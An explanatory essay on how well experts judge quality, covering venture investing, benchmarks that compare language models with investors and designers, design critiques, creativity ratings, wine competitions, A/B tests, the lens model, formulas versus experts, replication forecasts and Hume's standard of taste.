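Some venture firms succeed repeatedly, which looks like good evidence of skill. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson found that each additional stock market listing among a firm's first ten investments predicted a listing rate up to 8% higher among its later ones.

But early luck could produce the same pattern. If 1,000 firms with no skill each made ten investments, and each investment had a 10% chance of a listing, about 70 of the firms would have three or more listings. Founders would then want money from those firms because of their records, and other investors would invite those firms into better deals. The lucky firms would go on to do better than the rest without being better judges.

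Nanda and colleagues found evidence for this account. Early success came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, which firms could not consistently do again. Early success also led firms to invest at later stages and with more co-investors. Investing at later stages could by itself raise a firm's success rate, because those companies are closer to a listing. The advantage from early success faded over time, although a skilled firm's advantage could also fade if its best partners left.

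### Language models against investors

Researchers have recently begun to compare investors with language models. A model's training data may include what happened to a company founded in 2012, which would make the comparison unfair. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent this by removing names, employers, places and dates from 9,000 founder profiles. The models had to predict which founders' companies would be sold or listed for more than $500 million, or raise more than that amount.

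Removing founders' names is not enough to stop models from recognising them. When Chen and colleagues gave a model with web search the original career details of successful founders without their names, it identified 77% of them, compared with 15% from the final anonymised profiles. Anonymising also made the models worse at predicting success. Among the founders that GPT-4o predicted would succeed, the share who actually succeeded fell from 46% to 29%. Some of this drop may reflect the loss of useful details, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the models had mostly been recognising founders. *PHBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict funding from a product's launch, goes further and even rounds the number of votes each product received.

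GPT-4o's 29% success rate can't be compared directly with the 5.6% of top venture firms, because 9% of founders in the benchmark succeed and only 1.9% do in reality. If GPT-4o recognised successes and failures as well in the real pool as in the benchmark, about 7.4% of its picks would succeed, which is only slightly better than the top firms. *Policy Induction* (Mu, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system is 7.1 times as precise as top venture firms, but that ratio means little unless the system and the firms chose from pools with the same share of successes.

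Even with equal base rates, the investors' task is different because they can choose only from the companies that approach them or that they find, and they must compete with other firms for the best. Some comparisons also include very few human decisions. *DIALECTIC* (2026), another test of an AI system for evaluating start-ups, has only six companies in its investors' record.

Information can also leak through a web search. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) tested an AI system on the past investments of a British fund manager. Among 142 investments that were at least three years old, the system's scores correlated at 0.45 with the companies' returns, which looks much better than the 0.1 for the partners in Kerr and colleagues' study. But the system checked companies' claims against today's web, where successful companies have left more traces. For companies that had more than doubled in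 value, it found outside support for 64% of the factual categories it scored, compared with only 38% for companies that had failed. Tang and Carson therefore warn that their results may overstate the system's skill.

The surest way to keep answers from leaking into a test is to ask about outcomes that don't exist yet. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter in autumn 2025. Language models and people read the same anonymous summaries and predicted which projects would raise the most. The best model's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the final result, and several other models exceeded 0.60. Three investors with business school training scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the combined ranking of 346 managers scored 0.19.

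This is good evidence that the models predicted better than the managers. The lead over the best investor is less certain, because a difference this large could arise by chance about 6% of the time and the winning model was the best of 19. The three investors were current students or recent graduates. The outcome was also money raised from the public within weeks, which is very different from a company's value ten years later.

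Which human judges did best also depends on the measure. The best investor's overall ranking was much more accurate than the managers'. But the five projects that the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, while the investor's top five raised only 50% as much. The amount raised by a judge's top five is also the measure closer to an investor's profits. However, one project alone raised about 41% of the money that went to the five most successful, so this result depends heavily on who happened to put that project in their top five.

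## How designers and other judges of creative work rate it

Designers often judge a colleague's work before it is finished. In a design critique, a designer shows a draft, such as a payment screen for a banking app, and explains who will use it and what for. Colleagues ask questions and point out problems. One may object that the "cancel" button looks like the "pay" button, and another may sketch a different layout. The designer decides which comments to act on, revises the screen and often brings it back for another round. Eventually somebody has to decide whether it is good enough to release.

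A critique therefore produces both comments, which can improve the work, and a verdict on how good it is. Skill at either commenting or judging quality is not evidence of skill at the other. For example, a colleague who points out a confusing button has helped, even if they would have picked the worse of two finished screens.

In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025), Wu, Swearngin and colleagues at Apple asked 21 professional designers to give feedback on AI-made web pages in four ways. The researchers turned each piece of feedback into a pair of pages, one of which was meant to be better. When a designer had written comments or marked up a screenshot, a language model used that feedback to revise the page. Six researchers then picked the better page in each pair without knowing which was meant to be better.

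| What the designer did | How often the researchers picked the same page |
|---|---|
| Chose the better of two pages | 49.2% |
| Wrote comments, which a model carried out | 57.3% |
| Marked up a screenshot, which a model carried out | 63.6% |
| Revised the page | 76.1% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the researchers' choices were unrelated to the designers' bare verdicts. But the researchers agreed that the designers' revisions were improvements about 75% of the time.

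The pairs were not equally hard, though. When designers ranked two different pages, both had already passed a filter that removed obviously bad ones. A revision pair showed a page before and after a designer spent three or four minutes fixing it. The 76% shows that designers can make a page visibly better, but it doesn't show that they can rank different pages. Ranking is also the task they practise least. They estimated that it takes up 9% of their working time, compared with 33% for revising.

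*UXBench* (2026) tests comments on their own by asking people to compare critiques written by language models. People did not prefer the same model's critiques for all ten kinds of screen. But these preferences are also verdicts. To learn whether a critique helps, someone has to revise the screen as the critique suggests and compare the two versions.

### How little evaluators' problem lists overlap

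Software companies also pay evaluators to list the features of a product that will trouble its users. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) gave four evaluators the same four videotaped sessions of people using a product. Together the evaluators listed 93 different problems. All four found 20% of these problems, and 46% appeared on only one evaluator's list, which implies that the average evaluator found only about half of what the group found. The evaluators agreed more on severe problems: all four found 41% of those, and 22% appeared on only one list.

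Researchers call this the evaluator effect. They usually measure it by taking two evaluators and dividing the number of problems both listed by the number at least one listed. If each lists ten problems and four are the same, agreement is 4/16, or 25%. Kappa doesn't suit such lists because it also requires the number of problems both evaluators missed, which nobody knows.

Morten Hertzum and Niels Jacobsen reviewed studies of this kind in 2001. Average agreement ranged from 5% to 65%, as MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports. MeasuringU, a research firm, gives a later estimate of about 17% for evaluators who work under few common controls, in *Is What You See What You Get?*

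Some of the disagreement may come from how the reported problems were matched. Someone has to decide whether "the menu is confusing" and "users can't find the settings" describe the same problem, and only one of the studies covered in MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* explained its matching method.

Low overlap between evaluators matters much less for their comments than for their verdicts. If two evaluators find different real problems, both are right, and the designer can fix all the problems. A company therefore hires a second evaluator to find more problems, whereas a journal adds a referee partly to average out error. But a long combined list may include many "problems" that would never have bothered a user, and measuring overlap can't identify those.

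### Rating creativity without defining it

Many psychologists who study creativity measure it with the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Researchers ask people to make the same kind of thing, such as a collage or a short poem. Experts in the field then rate how creative each work is compared with the others in the set. The experts work separately, see the works in different random orders, and get no definition of creativity or scoring guide. The researchers check how well the ratings agree and then average them. The technique rests on the principle, stated in an entry in the Encyclopedia of Creativity, that a product is creative to the extent that people who know the field independently agree that it is.

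Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) report in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* that reliabilities typically exceed 0.70 and often reach the 0.90s. These figures describe the average of a panel, often with ten or more members, so they aren't directly comparable with the much lower figures for peer review. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse gives the reliability of one judge.

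| Reliability of the average of ten judges | Reliability of one judge |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 |

The middle row comes from a real study, in which Kaufman and colleagues had ten published poets rate 205 very short science fiction poems that students had written in ten minutes. A single poet's ratings had a reliability of about 0.33, almost the same as the 0.34 average for a single journal reviewer.

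Researchers who use only the judges' average rating are right to report the reliability of that average. But a reliability of 0.83 for the average doesn't show that individual poets agree about poems, so it isn't a good reason to trust one poet to judge a competition.

Kaufman and colleagues also had 106 students rate the poems. The students' average had a reliability of 0.94, higher than the poets', but only because there were so many of them; with ten students, it would have been 0.58. The two groups' averages correlated at 0.22, or about 0.25 after correcting for random error in both. Noise therefore can't explain the low correlation, and the students consistently liked something in the poems that the poets didn't.

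Kaufman and Baer (2012) report in *Beyond New and Appropriate* that the two groups' ratings of short stories correlated at 0.71. They argue that experts should prevail when the groups disagree, because a field's experts collectively define what counts as creative in it. On this view, no outside criterion could show that the experts are wrong, so the judgment of a work's creativity depends on who counts as an expert. In one of Amabile's first studies, artists' ratings of 22 girls' collages correlated at 0.65 with art teachers' ratings and at 0.44 with psychologists' ratings.

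Experts may also fail to agree at all. Kaufman and Baer describe a study of children's musical compositions in which music teachers agreed but three composers did not, so the researcher couldn't use the composers' ratings. Dropping such a panel is reasonable within one study, but if researchers do it routinely, published reliabilities will be higher than a new panel should expect.

### The same wine three times

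Few studies of creative work ask judges to rate the same thing twice, because the judges would remember it. Repeat ratings are easier with wine, since a judge can't recognise a glass by looking at it. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, served panels of four expert judges 30 wines at a time, including three samples from the same bottle. The study covered 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008.

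Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. A typical judge might score one bottle anywhere from 82 to 90, according to Phoenix New Times. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, just as grant reviewers agree more about what not to fund.

This is occasion noise that arose within a single tasting. Tasting thirty wines in a row would tire anyone's palate, and a wine tastes different after a sweet one than after a sour one. Hodgson's judges might be more consistent with five wines, but competitions award medals under conditions like these.

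Hodgson, who owns a small winery, also compared results across competitions. Of the wines that were entered in five competitions and won at least one gold, about 75% received no award in at least one of the others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*. This figure makes the competitions look less consistent than they are, because each wine had four other chances to win nothing. If a gold medallist had a 30% chance of winning nothing at each of the other four, 76% would do so at least once.

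The order in which musicians perform can affect how judges rank them. The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels draws lots to decide when each pianist plays, so the order has nothing to do with ability. Ginsburgh and van Ours, in *Expert opinion and compensation*, studied eleven consecutive competitions and found that the order correlated with the results.

The draw also let Ginsburgh and van Ours test whether a high placing helps a career or merely identifies the best pianists. They found that pianists who drew a favourable slot later had more success, so the placing itself must have helped them.

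Audiences at music competitions often prefer a different musician from the one the jury chooses. Asmat, Borowiecki and Law compared jury and audience prizes at 370 international competitions between 1979 and 2021, and found that both prizes went to the same musician 38% of the time. How low that is depends on the number of finalists, since a jury and audience choosing at random would agree 17% of the time with six finalists and 33% with three.

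### Testing design opinion on users

Companies can check web designers' opinions within weeks by running an online controlled experiment, or A/B test. The company shows the existing page to some visitors and a changed page to others, chosen at random, and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference in behaviour must come from the change. The company's belief in the new page can't produce that difference, whereas a publisher's belief in a book can raise its sales through a larger advertising budget.

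Only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they targeted (Kohavi, 2012). Another third made no difference and the rest made things worse, according to figures collected by the technology publisher O'Reilly. Booking.com reports that nine in ten of its ideas fail.

The teams chose these ideas because they expected them to work, so the failures show that a team's confidence is a poor reason to skip the test. They don't show that the teams lack judgment, because nobody tested most of the ideas the teams discarded, and if only one in ten of those would have worked, the teams were choosing well. A product that hundreds of people have already tuned is also hard to improve. But the teams also discard some good ideas. Kohavi and Thomke (2017) describe a change to the way Microsoft's search engine Bing displayed advertising headlines. Managers gave it low priority for more than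 six months, until an engineer ran a test that showed its value within hours.

An A/B test measures how a change affects one chosen number, for the visitors who came while the test ran. Clicks may rise because the change made the page clearer or because it made the page misleading. The test can't show whether the page is beautiful or whether people will still trust the company next year. A designer whose page loses may still have made the better design, but if they predicted that it would get more clicks, they were wrong.

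For a more direct check of judgment, Kohavi surveyed more than 200 practitioners, asking them to predict which page won in each of eight real tests. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, about what guessing would give if "no difference" was one of the options.

In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B testing to pick the winners of 50 past tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. They agreed with one another quite well, with a kappa of 0.53. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of their 15 votes would have a reliability of about 0.95, which is excellent by the usual rule of thumb, but it had no detectable validity.

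With only fifty questions, the study could have missed a weak ability to predict winners. The questions may also have been unusually hard. The original page had won only 30 of the 152 tests with a statistically significant result, but Dooskin drew half of the questions from tests it had won, so that always choosing the new page would do no better than chance. If the original page's wins were surprising, practitioners would do better in their ordinary work.

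Dooskin works for a company that sells AI evaluations of web pages, but the AI models also did poorly. Two Gemini models had a kappa of 0.74 with each other but only about 0.2 with the real outcomes. Dooskin suggests that people and models have learned the same folk wisdom about what makes a page work.

### How far designers agree about AI-made designs

Much of the recent evidence on how people judge design comes from AI-made work, because developers need ratings to compare and train their models. For *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 professional designers each compare the same 600 pairs of phone screens, all made by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), designers compared pairs of working websites. Other studies had a narrower focus: twenty experts rated illustrated explanations on seven qualities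 for *EduIllustrate* (2026), and two designers checked sets of images for *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026).

The table gives agreement beyond chance, as kappa or as Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for any number of judges.

| Question | Agreement between people |
|---|---|
| Do these two images show the same subject? | 0.93 |
| Is this set of designs consistent? | 0.89 |
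| Is this explanation logically coherent? | At least 0.80 |
| Is its layout good? | About 0.30 |
| Which of these two websites is better? | 0.31 |
| Which of these two phone screens is better? | 0.25 |

Designers agree very well on narrow questions of fact but poorly on which design is better. In Peng and colleagues' study, two designers comparing the same pair of screens picked the same one 62.4% of the time. They agreed most about forms (72%), which have a clear purpose and one main button, and least about screens such as logins and media players (54% to 57%). When 13 of the designers explained their choices on the most divisive pairs, they often described the same features but valued them differently. Some thought a dark screen looked premium, while others trusted a light one more.

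Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, argue that such disagreement is legitimate taste and that averaging it away discards information. Their 28 creative professionals agreed more on whether AI-made work followed its instructions than on whether it looked good. Agreement also changed as the work progressed. With five judges, the published figures correspond to an average correlation between two judges' rankings of 0.18 for first ideas for advertising images. This rose to 0.44 for the final refinements, when the judges were looking at things like legible type. For landing pages, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.17. By the final stage, all four models' pages had similar, fairly high scores, so there was less difference in quality to agree on.

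A designer's choice could also reflect a passing mood. Peng and colleagues could have tested this by showing designers the same pair again later, as Hodgson did with wine, but they collected only one choice per pair. They have indirect evidence that some of a designer's taste is stable. A model trained on one designer's choices correctly predicted 60.2% of that designer's other choices, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on twenty times as many choices from all the designers.

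No model could get these percentages anywhere near 100%, because designers often disagree with each other. If a share p of designers prefers one screen, two designers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the majority's answer matches a random designer with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. When average agreement is 0.624, the majority's answer can match individual designers at most 0.5 + √((0.624 − 0.5)/2), or about 75%, of the time. GPT-5 scored 57.7% without seeing any examples of a designer's choices, and another designer would score 62.4%.

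Comparisons between models and experts can also make the models look better than they are. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.72, while GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts' majority vote at 0.59, which the paper describes as 82% of the human ceiling. But a majority vote is less noisy than one expert's vote, so a typical expert would probably agree with the majority at more than 0.72. The same caution applies to *Design Creativity Bench* (2026), where reviewers agreed with one another 85% of the time about which AI-made designs were more alike, and the best model matched their pooled choice 88.5% of the time.

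High overall agreement can also hide errors that favour one product. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale*, a model judged whether two images showed the same subject, and its answers closely matched those the designers had agreed on (kappa = 0.89). But it rated all three systems higher than the designers did, two by 2.9 percentage points and the third by 14.3, so a developer who used it to rank them could have put the wrong one first.

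## Why experts disagree and when their judgment tracks quality

Taste is the ability to tell better work from worse without being able to state a full rule. Experts who can't explain a verdict may still be right. In the early 1990s, researchers studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who noticed life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. Through detailed interviews about particular babies, the researchers identified a set of warning signs, some not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

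The nurses' intuition was knowledge because they were responding to real signs of illness, and the blood tests could confirm it. A referee who senses that a paper is important may have the same kind of skill or only feel that they do.

### When intuition is skilled

The nurses are one of the examples in Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about whether to trust experts but mostly agreed. Both accept the economist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. An expert notices a cue and remembers what it means, much as a child recognises a dog without being able to define one.

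On this view, skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. A regular environment can still involve chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but the better bets win more over time. Long-term political forecasting lacks this regularity. In a large study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

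Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback when their own actions make their predictions come true. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician whose hunches about which patients would develop typhoid proved right because he was infecting them. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. A publisher that advertises only the novels it expects to sell also gets misleading feedback, because the advertising helps those novels sell.

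The first two rows of the table follow Kahneman and Klein's own examples. The other rows apply their conditions to the evidence on papers, grants, books, start-ups and designs.

| Field | Do the available cues predict the outcome? | What feedback do judges get? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | A clear result after every game |
| Weather forecasting | Well for temperature, less well for hail | A clear result, usually within a day |
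| Paper review | Well for some flaws, weakly for later influence | Often the decision, but seldom the paper's later fate |
| Grants | Weakly, and better for specialists | Results years later, for funded projects only |
| Publishing | Weakly, because luck and promotion affect sales | Sales of accepted books only |
| Venture investing | Somewhat for weak companies, poorly for the biggest successes | A few results after eight to twelve years |
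| Design | Well for some usability faults, poorly for which page will win a test | Quick where companies run A/B tests, otherwise sparse |

The same person can meet the conditions for reliable judgment on one task but not on another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. A biologist learns within weeks, from their own failed experiments, that an experiment without a control group is useless. Nobody gets comparable practice at spotting papers that will change a field. This may be why reviewers of papers and grants seem better at recognising weak work than outstanding work.

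Experts can't use their own confidence to judge which kind of task they face. Skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same, and people often feel most confident when the evidence is consistent, even if it is weak.

### Three ways to misjudge quality

Reviewers can't observe a proposal's quality directly, so they infer it from cues such as the applicant's record, the planned sample size and the clarity of the writing, and combine these into a score. The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared this to a lens, because the judge focuses scattered cues into a single impression.

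The lens model has a mathematical form, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) use in *Determinants of linear judgment* to compare judges across 259 tasks. One regression predicts the criterion from the cues, and another predicts the judge's scores from the same cues. The judge's accuracy, r, is the correlation between the scores and the criterion:

r = G·R_e·R_s + C·√((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

- R_e is how well the cues predict the criterion when a formula weights them as well as possible.
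- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is 1 if the judge gives the cues the right relative weights.
- R_s is how closely the judge's scores follow the judge's own usual weights.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the criterion and the scores that the regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge knows something useful that isn't on the list of cues, or combines the cues in a useful way that a weighted sum can't capture.

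If C is zero, accuracy is the product of the first three terms, so a low value for any one of them makes accuracy low. These hypothetical judges are equally inaccurate, but for different reasons.

| What goes wrong | R_e | G | R_s | Accuracy | Correlation between two such judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cues carry little information | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| The judge uses the wrong weights | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
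| The judge applies the weights inconsistently | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The last column assumes that both judges use the same weights and that their inconsistencies are unrelated. Only the third failure shows up as disagreement. In the first two rows, the judges agree closely but are still mostly wrong, like the practitioners who agreed about which web pages would win A/B tests but predicted no better than chance. Good cues can also stop indicating quality. For example, polished prose used to be a sign of effort, but AI can now produce it easily.

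Across Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks, G averaged 0.81, R_e 0.79, R_s 0.80 and accuracy 0.55, but most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with only two or three cues. With more than three cues, as in all the field studies, G averaged 0.71 instead of 0.88. In the field studies, judges were less consistent when the cues were less informative (the correlation between R_e and R_s was 0.52). Some of the disagreement among grant reviewers may therefore arise because proposals contain little information about how projects will turn out.

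Experts were no more accurate than novices overall. In the tasks that experts judged, C averaged 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices, which suggests that experts used valid information that the researchers hadn't listed. By the lens equation, though, that information added only about 0.06 to their accuracy.

Karelaia and Hogarth also found that people's judgment improved when they were given information about how the cues related to the outcome, but not when they learned only how each case turned out. This makes the second condition for skilled intuition harder to meet than it sounds. For example, an editor who learns that a novel sold badly doesn't learn whether the plot, the title or the cover was to blame. However, practice in these studies averaged only about 100 trials, and an expert may learn from outcomes over a much longer career.

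### Formulas against experts

If inconsistency and wrong weights cause much of the error, a formula should be able to compete with an expert. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported testing this on men who came before the Illinois parole board. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had ever held a job, and added up the points.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares the predictions of Burgess's parole formula with those of two prison psychiatrists. The formula was right about 86% of the men it predicted would keep to their parole and 51% of those it predicted would violate it. One psychiatrist scored 85% and 30%, and the other 80% and 51%. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the formula had to make a prediction for everyone.

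In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula, and found that the formula was more accurate in almost every one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the best-known later review, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were clearly better in 63 studies and human judges in 8, with little difference in the other 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

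Much of a formula's advantage over a judge comes from consistency. Suppose 70% of projects with a certain profile succeed. A formula that always predicts success for this profile is right 70% of the time. A judge who predicts success for a random 70% of them is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The judge can beat the formula only by knowing something that separates the successes from the failures within the profile.

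Even a formula that copies a judge can be more accurate than the judge. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg modelled how each of 29 clinicians used a personality test to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, such models would have had an average accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges. Copying removes only a judge's inconsistency, so it would raise the accuracy of the third judge in the table from 0.32 to 0.81, but that of the other two only to 0.36.

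The gain also seems to be smaller for experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) estimated how much accuracy would rise if a model of each judge replaced the judge, excluding studies in which people received feedback or a chance to learn. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the expert figure was not clearly different from zero. A model of an expert leaves out anything the expert knows beyond the listed cues.

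Recht argues that the rules of these contests make formulas win almost by definition. The possible outcomes are few, a machine can read the data, and the winner is whoever is right most often. If the future resembles the past, the best strategy under these rules is to count what happened in similar cases, which is what a statistical formula does. Meehl knew that a person can notice exceptions. A formula may predict that a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays will go this Friday, while a friend knows that the professor has just broken his leg. Meehl's answer was to count how often noticing such exceptions makes the human right, and in most studies it doesn't help enough to beat the formula.

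The more serious problem for fuzzy work is that a formula needs something to predict. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for using one include a reliable, measurable criterion and a supply of similar cases. A funder could easily build a formula that predicts citations, but if reviewers disagree about whether citations measure quality, the formula's accuracy won't resolve that disagreement. Meehl, too, thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

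A formula that copies a judge needs only the judge's past verdicts, so a funder could build one without any criterion, but couldn't then check whether the weights were right. Only 4 of Kaufmann and Wittmann's 52 tasks used an opinion as the criterion. One compared a graduate admissions committee's decisions with the faculty's later ratings of the students. The average gain from replacing judges with formulas in these four tasks was 0.03, but the margin of error was so wide that the formulas could have been much better or much worse than the judges.

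### Forecasting which studies will replicate

Researchers can test one part of scientific judgment by asking experts which published findings will hold up when the study is repeated. Anna Dreber and colleagues did this in 2015 with psychology studies that other teams were about to repeat. Researchers traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated, so the price of a contract served as a forecast. The market was right about 29 of the 41 studies with results, or 71%. That is only modestly better than predicting failure every time, which would have been right 61% of the time because only 16 studies replicated.

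Later projects gave stronger evidence that researchers as a group can tell, to some extent, which findings to trust. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four of these projects, covering 103 findings, about half of which replicated. The prediction markets were right 73% of the time. Their prices correlated with the results at 0.58, and the average answer in a simple survey did almost as well, at 0.56.

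Experts who predict whether a finding will replicate may not know much more than they could learn from its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) forecasts replications from the original p-values and an estimate of how large effects tend to be in each field. On 70 studies that researchers had tried to replicate, this method had an average squared error of 0.216, compared with 0.220 for prediction markets and 0.25 for always answering "50%". The difference between the method and the markets is too small to show that the method is better, but it did about as well with far less information. The markets also overestimated how often findings would replicate.

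Replication is itself a noisy criterion. Vu and Faridani estimate that a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05 has only a one-in-four chance of being significant again in a study of the same size. Many of the findings that fail to replicate reflect real effects that are smaller than the first study suggested, so a second study easily misses them. At that p-value, a failed replication raises the probability that the true effect is close to zero only from 16% to 21%, while a successful one lowers it to 2%. Experts who trusted a finding that failed to replicate may have been right about the effect. Replication also can't show whether the finding was worth publishing.

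### Hume's standard of taste

When experts disagree about whether a study will replicate, it is a sign that somebody is wrong, but when two critics disagree about a poem, it may be that neither is mistaken. The philosopher David Hume addressed this problem in his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757).

1. Beauty is a feeling in the person who perceives a work, and a feeling by itself can't be false.
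2. Even so, people dismiss some verdicts as absurd. Hume's example is ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton.
3. Human minds are alike enough that certain features of works tend to please them. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in eighteenth-century Paris.
4. People can fail to respond to these features because of inexperience, prejudice or dull perception, just as a fever spoils the taste of food.
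5. A few people largely avoid these faults. They have good sense and fine perception, have practised, have compared many works, and can set prejudice aside.
6. The joint verdict of such people is therefore the standard of taste.

The usual objection to asking qualified judges which works are good is that it is circular, because we seem to need to know which works are good before we can tell who is qualified.

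Hume replies that whether someone is practised or prejudiced is a question of fact. To illustrate fine perception, he adapts a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. Both say the wine is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom.

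This reply partly works. Serving a wine judge the same wine three times can test perception, and hiding authors' names can limit prejudice. But these methods address only whether a judge perceives accurately and fairly, and two poets who both notice every fault of rhythm can still prefer different poems. The third premise is also doubtful, since works may survive partly through luck and promotion, as popular songs did on the experimental music website. Without that premise, the qualified judges' agreement may reflect little more than a shared education.

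Hume expected qualified judges to disagree about some things. He thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that none of these preferences would be a mistake.

### Telling noise from legitimate difference

Experts may disagree because of noise, because they value different things, or because each knows something the others don't. Hume's wine tasters disagreed because each noticed something the other missed, and both were right. Hesselberg and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in the Norwegian grant data was specific to individual proposals, but their measure can't separate justified from unjustified differences.

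Asking the same judge twice would separate some of these causes of disagreement. Suppose two reviewers' scores for the same papers correlate at 0.34, the average for journals, and both reviewers score the papers again after they have forgotten them. If each reviewer's two sets of scores correlate at 0.80, about 20% of the variation in scores is occasion noise and 46% comes from stable differences between reviewers. If they correlate at only 0.40, occasion noise accounts for 60% and stable differences for 6%. The wine judges who gave the same wine both bronze and gold scores were showing occasion noise, which legitimate differences in taste can't explain.

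An editor could test whether a stable difference between two reviewers comes from knowledge by passing one reviewer's facts on to the other. A reviewer who learns that a method has already failed elsewhere may change their mind. The editor would have to leave out the first reviewer's name and score, because people also change their scores to fit in.

If reviewers accept the same facts and still disagree, the editor can ask what each is trying to judge. If both are predicting citations, at least one is weighing the facts wrongly, and the paper's eventual citations will help show which. If one wants rigorous papers and the other wants original ones, no later outcome can show that either is wrong. The designers who noticed the same dark screen but valued it differently seem to disagree in this second way.

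Disagreement makes decisions unstable even when it is legitimate. Hesselberg and colleagues compare it to a thermometer whose readings, taken moments apart, differ by 3 °C. Nobody could rely on that thermometer, however good the reason for the difference. An applicant whose proposal fails because the panel happened to prefer rigour to originality is as unlucky as one whose reviewer was tired. Averaging more scores would help with both problems, but it would also produce a compromise between rigour and originality that no panel member might want.

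## Ways to get a better signal from the same experts

### Averaging independent ratings

The simplest method is to have several experts rate the work separately and take the mean. Their errors partly cancel, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts, but only the part of the error that they don't share. Let s² be the variance of one judge's error, and c the correlation between two judges' errors about the same work. The mean of k judges then has an error variance of

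s²·(c + (1 − c)/k)

Adding judges shrinks (1 − c)/k but leaves c untouched. With c = 0.3, the error variance never falls below 30% of one judge's.

| Judges averaged | Error variance, compared with one judge | Independent judges who would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 3 | 53% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 31% | 3.3 |

The last column is k / (1 + (k − 1)c), a conversion that Clemen and Winkler derived in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). A large panel can also look more trustworthy than it is. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the example of twelve judges whose training is so similar that their biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their judgments cuts random noise to 0.29 of one judge's, but reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would.

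To measure c, we need to know the right answers, because experts' ratings can also correlate when the experts all recognise good work. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts and 0.84 to 0.97 between sports forecasters, but these figures mix shared knowledge with shared error. In their model, judges' verdicts correlate mainly because the cues they use are correlated with each other, so even judges who weigh the cues differently reach similar verdicts.

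A less accurate judge can be the better addition to a panel if their scores correlate less with those of the existing judges. Suppose an expert's scores correlate with quality at 0.4. Adding an equally accurate colleague whose scores correlate with the expert's at 0.7 raises the average's correlation with quality to 0.43. Adding an outsider whose scores correlate with quality at only 0.3, but with the expert's at 0.2, raises it to 0.45.

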